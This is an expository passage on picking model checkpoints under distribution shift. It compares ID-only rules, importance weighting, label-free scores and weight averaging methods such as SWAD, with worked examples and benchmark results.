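A hospital may have thousands of scans from a new machine but no diagnoses for them, or it may have no scans because the machine hasn't arrived yet. A developer can still compare checkpoints using in-distribution (ID) data alone or unlabelled target inputs, if there are any. Each method depends on an assumption about the shift, because no method works for all shifts.

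### Why an assumption is unavoidable

The cow and camel example showed that no rule using only ID data can find the best checkpoint for every possible target. Liu and colleagues prove that choosing at random doesn't help. Because the rule uses only ID data, its chance of picking any given checkpoint is the same for both targets in that example. The two targets have no best checkpoint in common, so the rule can't be certain to pick a best one for both.

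The argument also covers rules that use unlabelled target inputs, since the two targets contain the same image and differ only in its label. But it places no restriction on the target, and real shifts are less adversarial.

### Ranking near-ties by the quality of their probabilities

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, accuracy-constrained reliability selection, needs only ID validation data. It assumes that a checkpoint with trustworthy probabilities on ID data will also have better ones on the target. The rule has four steps:

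1. Keep every checkpoint whose ID accuracy is within 0.5 points of the highest.
2. For each of these, measure the NLL and the class-wise calibration error. The second is low if, for example, about 80 of every 100 images to which the checkpoint gives an 80 percent chance of "cow" really are cows.
3. Rescale each measure so that the best remaining checkpoint scores 0 and the worst scores 1.
4. Choose the checkpoint whose larger rescaled score is lowest.

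In this invented example, a fourth checkpoint with 90.9 percent ID accuracy has already dropped out.

| Step | ID accuracy | NLL | Calibration error | Rescaled NLL | Rescaled calibration error | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2200 | 91.6 | 0.30 | 0.034 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2600 | 91.8 | 0.34 | 0.024 | 0.4 | 0 | **0.4** |
| 3000 | 92.0 | 0.40 | 0.030 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The usual rule would keep step 3000, and this one keeps step 2600.

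Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 540 training runs, each with 51 checkpoints. The runs covered three image datasets, five training methods, four choices of target domain and nine combinations of random seeds. They used the 180 PACS runs to develop the rule, so the fairer test is the 360 runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. In those runs, average target accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so the data are also compatible with a small loss. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats runs that share seeds as independent.

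The new rule did improve the predicted probabilities. It lowered target NLL by 0.030 on average (interval 0.012 to 0.048) and also reduced two measures of calibration error. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence in the same way as dividing the log-odds by 5 in the earlier example, gives this benefit with less effort and needs only ID data. In a separate comparison, it lowered the NLL of the usual rule's choices from 2.18 to 1.95 and that of the new rule's choices from 2.19 to 1.97, so the new rule gave no further benefit when combined with temperature scaling.

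The accuracy limit in the first step is essential. The table shows the average target accuracy, in percent, for four rules, and how often the third rule chose the model as it was before any training on the task.

| Dataset | Usual rule | Accuracy-constrained rule | Lowest calibration error | Lowest NLL | Untrained model chosen by calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 60.9 | 61.1 | 1.9 | 60.4 | 96% of runs |
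| PACS | 80.7 | 80.6 | 52.2 | 80.0 | 41% of runs |
| TerraIncognita | 42.7 | 43.0 | 28.2 | 42.8 | 29% of runs |

OfficeHome has 65 classes. An untrained model gives each class a probability of about 1/65 and is right about one time in 65, so it is almost perfectly calibrated even though it is useless. NLL alone doesn't have this weakness, because it also penalises uninformative predictions.

Liu and colleagues also bound how much true ID accuracy the rule can give up. With T checkpoints and n_e validation examples from each of E training domains, every checkpoint that passes the first step has, with probability at least 1 − α, a true ID accuracy within δ + 2r of the best, where δ is the permitted loss and

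r = 100 · √( ln(2T/α) / (2E²) · Σ 1/n_e ).

For 51 checkpoints, three domains with 1,000 examples each and 95 percent confidence, r is about 3.6 points. The guarantee is then 7.6 points, far looser than the 0.5-point limit on measured accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy or calibration on the target, and it doesn't apply if the validation scores influenced training.

Among checkpoints within half a point of the best, ID accuracy had almost no relation to target accuracy, with average rank correlations of −0.05 to 0.14 on the three datasets. A developer can therefore choose among these checkpoints for another reason, such as better probabilities, and lose very little evidence about target accuracy.

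### Adding a penalty for domain discrepancy

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, use a different second criterion. They measure how differently a checkpoint represents the training domains, with the same distance between average features (MMD) that Napoli and White use to split data. Their rule minimises

0.8 · classification loss + 0.2 · MMD

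on held-out ID data. It first discards the 5 percent of candidates with the lowest classification loss and the half with the highest.

Using low discrepancy between training domains to choose a checkpoint assumes that features shared by photographs, art and cartoons will also carry over to sketches. This assumption fails if the training domains share a shortcut. For example, if cows stand on grass in all of them, a checkpoint that detects grass can have a low discrepancy and still fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

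Lyu and colleagues support the rule with a theorem about the smallest possible discrepancy between the training and unseen domains when classification loss must stay below a limit. They prove that this minimum never rises as the limit is relaxed. This result is nearly automatic, since a looser limit only adds options, and it would hold even if the minimum never changed and there were no trade-off. The rule can also measure discrepancy only among the training domains, not between them and the unseen domain.

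In tests with 12 training methods, the rule beat the usual rule for seven methods on PACS, eight on VLCS and nine on ColoredMNIST. These counts overstate the improvement. On PACS, average accuracy fell from 84.4 to 84.0 percent because three methods lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points. It rose from 78.0 to 78.5 percent on VLCS and from 10.2 to 11.4 percent on ColoredMNIST, where even the most accurate of the chosen models misclassified 84 percent of the images. The results have no confidence intervals, so these differences could be noise.

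### Weighting ID examples to resemble the target

Unlabelled target inputs show which kinds of input will be common. Importance-weighted validation, the method of Sugiyama and colleagues, uses this information to reweight the labelled ID examples:

weighted accuracy = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · c(x_i), with w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

Here c(x_i) is 1 if the checkpoint gets example i right and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the input distributions in the ID and target data. On average over ID data, each input x contributes p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · c(x) = q(x) · c(x), which is its contribution to target accuracy.

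In the satellite-image example, 900 of the 1,000 validation images come from region R and 100 from region S, but the target is half R and half S. The weights are therefore 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for R and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for S. The first checkpoint gets 855 R images and 60 S images right, so its weighted accuracy is (855 · 5/9 + 60 · 5)/1000, or 77.5 percent. The second gets 828 R images and 80 S images right, for a weighted accuracy of 86 percent. Both scores equal the checkpoints' true average accuracies on the target, so the method correctly selects the second.

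Large weights make the score noisy. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much information is left after weighting. Here it is 360, so the 1,000 weighted images give about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 images had come from region S, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. Changing the answer on one of those 10 images would then move the score by 5 points.

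Developers rarely know p and q, so they usually train a second classifier to distinguish ID inputs from target inputs. If this classifier gives an input probability d of being a target input, the input's weight is d/(1 − d) multiplied by the ratio of ID to target inputs in the second classifier's training data.

The method assumes that the shift is a covariate shift and that every kind of target input occurs in the ID data. Data from a new type of scanner violate the second assumption. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) suspect that several standard image benchmarks also violate it.

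Deep embedded validation (DEV) is a variant for neural networks that computes the weights from a network's features and tries to reduce the noise. The true average weight is 1, so a sample average above 1 means that the sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted examples. DEV corrects the average weighted loss L̄ accordingly:

DEV = L̄ − η(W̄ − 1), with η = Cov(L, W) / Var(W),

where W̄ is the average weight. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which introduced DEV in 2019, reports that its choices came close to those made with target labels. Later tests were much less favourable, partly because the score can become enormous when the weights hardly vary and the denominator is near zero.

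### Confidence and agreement

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) estimates target accuracy from a checkpoint's confidence, using a separate threshold for each checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint is 90 percent accurate on in-distribution validation data. The developer finds the threshold that the confidence falls below on 10 percent of those examples, say 0.6. If the confidence is below 0.6 on 25 percent of the target inputs, the estimated target accuracy is 75 percent.

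Estimating accuracy from confidence assumes that low confidence is linked to error in the same way in the training and test distributions. A spurious feature can break that link. For example, a checkpoint that recognises camels by the sand may label a cow on a beach "camel" with 0.99 confidence, and the method would count that as correct.

Agreement between models can also be measured without labels, since two models agree on an input whenever they make the same prediction, right or wrong. Baek and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line across models, ID and OOD agreement between pairs of neural networks lie on almost the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement using unlabelled target inputs, then use it to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

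In its simplest form, this method doesn't help choose a checkpoint, because a rising line keeps the checkpoints in the order of their ID accuracy, as the usual rule does. It is more useful for checking that rule. If the agreements don't lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. The check can fail when models share a shortcut, since checkpoints that all mistake cows on beaches for camels agree perfectly even though they are all wrong.

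Agreement between checkpoints can also provide a substitute for the missing labels. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) uses each of 13 label-free scores to shortlist one checkpoint from every training algorithm. The method averages the shortlisted checkpoints' predictions to give each target scan a provisional label, then picks the checkpoint that best matches these labels. Over seven shifts between collections of brain scans or chest X-rays, its choices averaged 84.5 percent accuracy, compared with 81.5 for the best single score and 90.8 for oracle selection. The method relies on the shortlisted checkpoints making different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the provisional labels will contain it, and the method will favour checkpoints that make it.

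### Entropy, neighbourhoods and clusters

Some scores use only a checkpoint's predictions on the target inputs. The entropy of one prediction is −Σ p_j ln p_j, where p_j is the probability of class j, and it is low when the model is confident. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest average entropy assumes that confident models are accurate. But a checkpoint that gives "cat" a probability of 1 for every image has an average entropy of zero, the best possible score, whether or not the images show cats.

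InfoMax corrects for this by subtracting the average entropy of the predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. A model that confidently labels every image "cat" scores 0, whereas one that confidently labels half the images "cat" and half "dog" scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The second model gets that score even if all its labels are wrong. InfoMax also favours evenly spread predictions, which is harmful when the target classes are uneven. If 5 percent of patients are ill, a perfect, fully confident classifier scores about 0.20, while one that confidently declares half of them ill scores 0.69.

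Soft neighbourhood density (SND) scores a network using its features instead of its predictions. The score is high when each target input has many other target inputs close to it in feature space, on the assumption that good features form dense groups. A network that maps all inputs to almost the same point also gets a high score, although it can't tell any classes apart.

A cluster score measures how well a checkpoint's predicted labels match the groups that k-means finds in the target features. The method assumes that these groups correspond to the classes. If the features and the predictions both group animals by background, the score is high even though the labels are wrong.

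### Comparisons with oracle selection

Most tests of these scores come from unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a model trains on both labelled ID data and unlabelled target inputs. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared three scores on 11 image shifts, using them to choose algorithms and training settings as well as checkpoints. They also tried a filter that discards any checkpoint whose ID accuracy is below 98 percent of the unadapted model's. The table gives the chosen models' average target accuracy, in percent.

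| Score | No filter | With ID filter | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 68.2 | 68.7 | 82.6 |
| DEV | 3.1 | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| SND | 3.2 | 3.2 | 82.2 |

Without the ID-accuracy filter, DEV chose models that were no better than guessing. SND chose such models even with the filter, so a model can keep its ID accuracy while its target features collapse. The filter's threshold came from target labels, which a developer wouldn't have, but excluding checkpoints with poor ID accuracy is still sound.

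*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compares 15 scores using six adaptation algorithms on 21 image shifts. These are some of its averages, with the rank correlation between each score and target accuracy.

| Score | Target accuracy of chosen models (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection | 69.9 | |
| V-measure, a cluster score | 66.3 | 0.65 |
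| ID accuracy | 65.6 | 0.50 |
| InfoMax | 64.5 | 0.36 |
| Entropy | 62.1 | 0.30 |
| MMD between ID and target data | 51.6 | 0.30 |
| SND | 34.5 | −0.15 |

The unadapted model, chosen by ID accuracy, reached 63.5 percent. On average, adapted models chosen by entropy, MMD or SND did worse than the unadapted model. Choosing by the best score beat choosing by ID accuracy by less than a percentage point, and each figure comes from the data split on which that score did best. The leading scores worked better on target inputs held out of adaptation than on those used for it.

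Ericsson and colleagues also tested adaptation to one small batch of target images at a time. The V-measure, which was the best score in another setting, could do very badly here. On OfficeHome, selecting by V-measure gave versions of one algorithm that averaged 9 percent accuracy, although the candidates included the unadapted model, which had 57 percent accuracy.

A larger study, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), used a million checkpoints from ten algorithms. Even with the best score for each algorithm, the chosen models were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than the oracle's. Finding the best score for each algorithm required target labels, so a developer without them should expect to lose more accuracy. Plain ID accuracy was the best score for six of the ten algorithms. Its typical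 mistake on the DomainNet images was to put the unadapted model first, though it ranked most checkpoints correctly.

Lalou and colleagues tested a wider range of data, including text, tables and brain signals, mostly with simpler models. Importance-weighted accuracy correlated at 0.56 with target accuracy, while entropy, DEV and SND had almost no correlation with it. Circular validation did best, at 0.71. It adapts a model to the target data, uses that model's predictions as labels to adapt a second model back to the ID data, and checks whether the second model recovers the original ID labels. Because this requires a second training run, it is better suited to choosing training settings than to choosing a checkpoint. The correlations combine many datasets, so they may partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets.

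The gaps were similar for medical images. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) scored over 80,000 checkpoints on 11 shifts with 13 label-free scores. Even when the best score for each shift was picked with hindsight, the selected models had an average accuracy of 78.2 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the oracle. No score was consistently reliable. For example, InfoMax had an average rank correlation with target accuracy of 0.82 for one algorithm and 0.20 for another.

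The choice also gets harder when the candidates are more varied. On one pair of brain-scan collections, ID loss ranked the checkpoints of a single algorithm fairly well (0.57) but not the leading checkpoints of all the algorithms together (−0.04). This is mildly encouraging for a developer with only one run, but the single-algorithm figure pools three runs with different settings, and early checkpoints can inflate it. Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints within single runs, but their rules use no target inputs. How well the target-based scores rank the late checkpoints of one run remains largely untested.

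### Matching the method to the data

When the ID data come from a single source and no target data are available, the usual rule is still the sensible default, and NLL can be used to choose among near-ties. If the data come from several domains, holding domains out is more informative but requires more training. In a smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues, holding domains out gave a target NLL 0.12 lower than their own rule did, with no clear difference in accuracy, and took 216 extra runs.

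Unlabelled target inputs are most useful when the shift mainly changes how common each kind of input is. Importance weighting suits this case if the effective sample size stays reasonably large. If the target contains new kinds of input, the evidence favours excluding checkpoints with poor ID accuracy, then comparing the checkpoint selected using a cluster score with those selected using several other scores. The candidates should include the unadapted model. If the scores disagree widely, none of them should be trusted much.

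At that point, labelling a few target examples helps more than trying another label-free score. Xiong and colleagues labelled a small part of each target set, between 5 and 25 brain scans or 1 to 5 percent of the other images, and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on it. The average result rose from 74.8 percent with the fewest labels to 79.5 percent with the most, which is slightly above the result from the best label-free score chosen in hindsight. The final evaluation included the labelled images, so these results are slightly inflated.

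Labels are most useful on inputs where the leading checkpoints disagree. If two checkpoints give the same answer on 940 of 1,000 target inputs, those 940 don't affect which is more accurate, so labelling the other 60 is enough to calculate the exact difference in their accuracy over all 1,000.

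## Allowing for noise: validation size, reporting and weight averaging

Even with the right kind of validation data, a developer may have only a few hundred labelled examples, while the late checkpoints of a run often differ in score by a point or less. A checkpoint can then rank first by chance. More examples reduce this noise. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can also reduce it, and sometimes gives a better model than any of them.

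### Sampling error in a score and in a difference

If a checkpoint's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent examples has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

At 80 percent accuracy on 300 examples, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 4.5 points either side of the score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

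Differences between checkpoints are easier to measure. The developer normally scores every checkpoint on the same examples, and a hard example tends to defeat all of them, so much of the error cancels. Let u be the share of examples that only the first checkpoint gets right, and v the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is v − u, and its standard error is

√( (u + v − (u − v)²) / n ).

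Suppose two checkpoints give these results on 300 examples.

| | Second checkpoint right | Second checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint right | 236 | 4 |
| First checkpoint wrong | 16 | 44 |

The first checkpoint scores 80 percent and the second 84. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, which gives a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 6.9 points in favour of the second. If the developer had scored each checkpoint on its own set of 300 examples, the standard error would have been 3.1 points and the interval would have run from −2.1 to 10.1, too wide to show which is better.

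Even with pairing, measuring small differences requires a large validation set. At the same rate of disagreement, reducing the standard error of the difference to half a point takes about 2,700 examples.

### Why the best score is too high

The checkpoint with the highest score probably got that score partly by chance. Suppose every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 80 percent and the developer scores them all on 300 examples. The table shows how many percentage points above 80 the highest score will be on average. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the checkpoints' errors, close to that in the paired example.

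| Number of checkpoints | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

The excess grows quickly with the first few checkpoints compared and more slowly after that. It is smaller when one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, because that checkpoint would be selected even without favorable noise.

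Chang and colleagues measured this inflation in 75 SFT runs. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

### What a larger validation set gains

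The same study tested three claims that are easy to confuse: that more validation data improve the choice of checkpoint, that a selection rule beats choosing by validation loss, and that the rule beats keeping the last checkpoint. A rule can improve with more validation data and beat choosing by validation loss, yet still do no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

The main analysis used 60 runs on mathematical problems, covering 19 combinations of model, dataset and training settings. The models had 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and each run produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. Across the larger set of 75 runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, so the choice of checkpoint seemed to matter.

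Chang and colleagues compared three rules. The first takes the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. The second, checkpoint agreement, needs no labels. It finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, then takes the checkpoint whose answers match these most often. The third takes the checkpoint with the lowest NLL. They applied each rule to 32 validation examples and to larger sets, up to the full 305 to 313, and averaged over 200 random orderings of the examples. They then scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions.

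They repeated the experiment with 12 new runs on commonsense questions, fixing the protocol before training. In a third analysis, they applied a larger validation set of 1,024 distinct questions to 12 existing runs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives gains in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The last two columns use the full validation set.

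| Runs | Rule | Full set instead of 32 examples | Compared with lowest NLL | Compared with last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Maths | Agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Commonsense | Accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
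| Commonsense | Agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| GSM8K | Accuracy | +0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) | +0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) | +0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |
| GSM8K | Agreement | +0.10 (−0.29 to 0.31) | +0.14 (−0.94 to 0.80) | +0.03 (−0.28 to 0.39) |

Every interval in the last column includes zero. In the maths runs, choosing by accuracy on 32 examples gave a checkpoint 0.31 points worse on average than the last one, and using the full validation set only made up this loss. Choosing by NLL was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint (interval 0.09 to 1.37), which makes the advantage over NLL less impressive.

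Selection may still be useful despite these results. In the maths runs, the interval for choosing by accuracy includes an average gain or loss of about a third of a point. Results also varied across the 19 combinations, with that rule beating the last checkpoint in 9 and losing to it in 10. The learning rate decayed during every run, which may have made the last checkpoint unusually hard to beat.

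The study addresses sampling error rather than distribution shift. Its maths validation questions are reworked training problems from the same two collections as the test questions. When the test data differ more from the validation data than they do here, checkpoint selection has a second source of error that more in-distribution data cannot remove.

In the invented five-checkpoint trajectory, a larger ID set would only make the choice of step 3200 more certain. A small one would sometimes rank step 1600 first by chance, and that checkpoint is 5 points better on the target. Just 100 labelled target examples would rank step 400 above step 3200 about 97 percent of the time, even if the two checkpoints' errors were independent. They would be little help in choosing between steps 400 and 800, but picking the worse one would lose only 2 points of target accuracy.

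### Averaging the weights along a run

Each training step uses a different batch of examples, so the weights fluctuate as they improve. Suppose a model has one weight, w, its loss is w², and training alternates between w = 1 and w = −1. Every checkpoint has a loss of 1, so choosing among them can't give a lower loss, but averaging two successive checkpoints gives w = 0, which has a loss of 0.

*Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to image classifiers on five of the DomainBed datasets. It found that target accuracy could swing widely during a run while ID validation accuracy stayed fairly steady. A developer choosing by ID accuracy could therefore pick a checkpoint with either high or low target accuracy.

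Their remedy is a simple moving average of the weights,

θ̂(t) = (1 / (t − t₀ + 1)) · Σ θ(s), summed over s from t₀ to t,

where θ(s) is the full set of weights after step s. They set t₀ to 100, soon after the start of fine-tuning. The training program updates this average at every step, which takes one extra copy of the weights and almost no computation. The developer then scores the averaged models instead of the ordinary checkpoints and applies the usual rule to them.

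The table shows the rank correlation between ID validation accuracy and target accuracy within a run, averaged over each dataset's target domains.

| Dataset | Ordinary checkpoints | Averaged weights | Target domains with a higher correlation after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3 of 4 |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 | 2 of 4 |
| Office-Home | 0.35 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.17 | 0.73 | 4 of 4 |
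| DomainNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |

With averaging, ID accuracy predicted target accuracy much better on two datasets, but not on VLCS. On the photographs in PACS, the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.38. Some of the improvement elsewhere may come from smoother accuracy curves. If ID and target accuracy both rise steadily throughout a run, their rank correlation is 1, but the best model is simply the last one. This probably explains the perfect correlation on DomainNet.

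Averaging also raised mean target accuracy over the five datasets, from 64.0 percent with ordinary training to 66.5 percent. The gain was larger with two stronger pretrained models (3.9 and 5.0 points). In a separate test on familiar domains, averaging raised accuracy on PACS from 94.4 to 96.8 percent, so the OOD gain did not come with a loss of ID accuracy.

Even with weight averaging, ID accuracy poorly predicted which of several separate runs would do best on the target. Arpit and colleagues avoided choosing a run by averaging the predictions of six weight-averaged models, one from each run. This ensemble of averages reached 68.0 percent, but using it takes six times as much computation as using a single model.

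### How SWAD chooses what to average

Averaging from near the start can include poor early weights, and averaging to the end can include overfitted ones. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, proposed choosing the interval from the validation loss. SWAD stands for stochastic weight averaging densely, where "densely" means that the average includes the weights after every training step. The procedure has three steps:

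1. Start the interval at the first evaluation whose loss is no higher than the losses at the next two.
2. Multiply that loss by a tolerance, usually 1.3.
3. End the interval when the loss goes above this limit and stays there for six evaluations in a row.

For example, suppose successive validation losses are 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.42, 0.43, 0.41, 0.47, 0.50, 0.54, 0.55, 0.56, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61. The interval starts at the third evaluation, where the loss is 0.40. The ninth evaluation is the first of six in a row above the limit of 0.52. SWAD therefore averages the weights from every step between the third and ninth evaluations.

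The table gives target accuracy in percent for both averaging methods, each alongside the accuracy of ordinary training run by the same researchers. "Fixed interval" is an older form of averaging that uses checkpoints taken every 100 steps near the end of training.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Arpit and colleagues) | 84.4 | 77.1 | 66.6 | 48.3 | 43.6 | 64.0 |
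| Moving average from step 100 | 87.5 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 66.5 |
| Ordinary training (Cha and colleagues) | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| Fixed interval | 86.9 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 65.6 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points over ordinary training, measured from an earlier published average of 63.3 percent. The gain over their own rerun of ordinary training, which trained three times as long on DomainNet, is 2.7 points, almost the same as the gain from the simpler moving average.

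On PACS and VLCS, Cha and colleagues also tried choosing the interval whose average had the highest validation accuracy. Target accuracy was 82.4 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for the standard procedure. Searching through many intervals can select one that scored well by chance, just as searching through many checkpoints can.

Researchers disagree about why averaging helps under a shift. Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to flat minima, regions where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss. They prove that target loss is below the sum of the highest training loss near the chosen weights, a measure of the shift, and a statistical error term. This bound gives a reason to seek flat minima, but it doesn't show that flatness causes the gain. Another method that seeks flat minima had no significant effect on target accuracy in their PACS test (85.5 percent, compared with 85.3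 for ordinary training).

Arpit and colleagues suggest instead that an averaged model behaves like an ensemble of its checkpoints, whose mistakes partly cancel. Their measurements on one TerraIncognita run support this approximation. They note that averaging would then reduce only the errors that vary between checkpoints. If every checkpoint labels cows on beaches as camels, the averaged model probably will too.

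### Interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning can raise ID accuracy while damaging abilities that the pretrained model already had. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes combining checkpoints as a way to improve accuracy and robustness together. The simplest combination lies on the straight line between the pretrained weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

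θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Setting α to 0 gives the pretrained model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The two-feature regression model shows how an intermediate value can be better than either. In the early-peak run, the best weights are 1 and 0.5 on ID data but 1 and −0.5 on the target. Suppose pretraining gave weights of 0.7 and 0, and fine-tuning moved them to 1 and 0.5.

| α | First weight | Spurious weight | ID risk | Target risk |
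|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.100 |

The halfway model has the lowest target risk because it gains half of the improvement in the first weight and only half of the spurious weight. In a large network, outputs do not change in proportion to the weights, so a developer has to test each mixture. The best α also depends on the target. Selecting on ID validation data would give α = 1 here, and trying many values on a small target sample inflates the best score again.

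### Averaging in language models

Benchmark scores of language models fluctuate during pretraining too. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. In every task category except translation, scores kept rising and falling between nearby checkpoints, even late in training. Larger models' scores were not consistently more stable.

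Averaging the weights of the most recent 2 to 20 checkpoints raised the largest model's overall score from 0.477 to about 0.483. It also lowered the score's standard deviation over the last fifth of training from 0.006 to about 0.004.

Nishida and colleagues also explain why averaging makes the scores steadier. If the checkpoints are close together, the averaged model's score is roughly the average of their scores, which changes more slowly than any single score. This doesn't account for the small improvement in scores, which must come from something left out of the explanation, such as the curvature in the example with loss w².

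Some developers now release an averaged model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model made by averaging the last six pretraining checkpoints, which were 25 steps apart, with more weight on the later ones. Its developers found the average consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in that window. This weighting makes sense if the model is still improving, and *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) notes that equal weights are often not best in practice for this reason. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that averaging during pretraining helps more when the learning rate is high and the checkpoints are far enough apart.

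None of these language-model experiments deliberately separated ID from OOD data. The direct evidence that averaging weights along a training run improves OOD accuracy still comes mainly from the 2021 image experiments.

A developer can also average scores across checkpoints instead of averaging weights, which gives a fairer comparison between training methods. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial strings of brackets helps a language model learn grammar. For one 500-million-parameter model, the method appeared to add 2.93 points on a grammar test at step 10,000. The average effect over six checkpoints from the second half of training was −0.28 points, and the method improved the score at only two of the six.

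### When averaging fails

Averaging checkpoints works only if the weights between them also make a good model. Suppose the loss is (w² − 1)², which is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. The average of these two solutions is w = 0, where the loss is 1. Large networks can have the same problem, because separate training runs may arrange equivalent features in incompatible ways.

Models that share part of their training are usually safer to average. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that averaging such models typically doesn't reduce accuracy much, including when they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. But shared pretraining doesn't guarantee a gain. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) averaged image models that had been fine-tuned with different settings, and some averages were considerably better than the best single model while others were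 worse. Averaging models from different pretraining seeds failed, even with a method designed to align their weights first. Checkpoints from one run can also be too far apart to average well, for instance if the data or learning rate changed abruptly between them.

Averaging also can't reverse a steady decline. In the five-checkpoint trajectory, target accuracy is 69 percent at step 1600 and 64 percent at step 3200. If those checkpoints are close enough for the approximation of Nishida and colleagues to hold, averaging their weights would give an accuracy of about 66.5 percent, well below the 76 percent at step 400. The developer has to find the right part of the run before averaging within it. On VLCS, the published baseline accuracy was 77.5 percent. Fixed-interval averaging lowered it to 76.6 percent, while SWAD, which chose the interval from the validation loss, raised it to 79.1 percent.

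An averaged model is therefore one more candidate and needs its own validation score, alongside those of the last checkpoint and the best single checkpoint.

### What to report

A reasonable choice of checkpoint can still be hard for others to check. Shi and Chen (2026), in *Paritok-4B*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to shorten the files and program output that coding agents read. It learned from compressions written by a larger teacher model, which either shortened a passage or dropped it entirely. They compared the last five checkpoints on 100 passages from code repositories that were not in the training data.

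| Step | Same keep-or-drop decision as the teacher (%) | Share of the teacher's drops matched (%) | Output length (% of input) | Textual similarity to the teacher (chrF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 47 | 29 | 23.3 | 30.1 |
| 2,000 (released) | 49 | 24 | 23.6 | 34.2 |
| 2,200 | 50 | 32 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| 2,400 | 49 | 24 | 23.1 | 34.4 |
| 2,538 (last) | 50 | 20 | 25.0 | 34.8 |

Shi and Chen released step 2,000, although they acknowledge that step 2,200 scores marginally best on the published measures. Those measures can hardly distinguish the two, because the checkpoints' scores on keep-or-drop decisions differ by one point and each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

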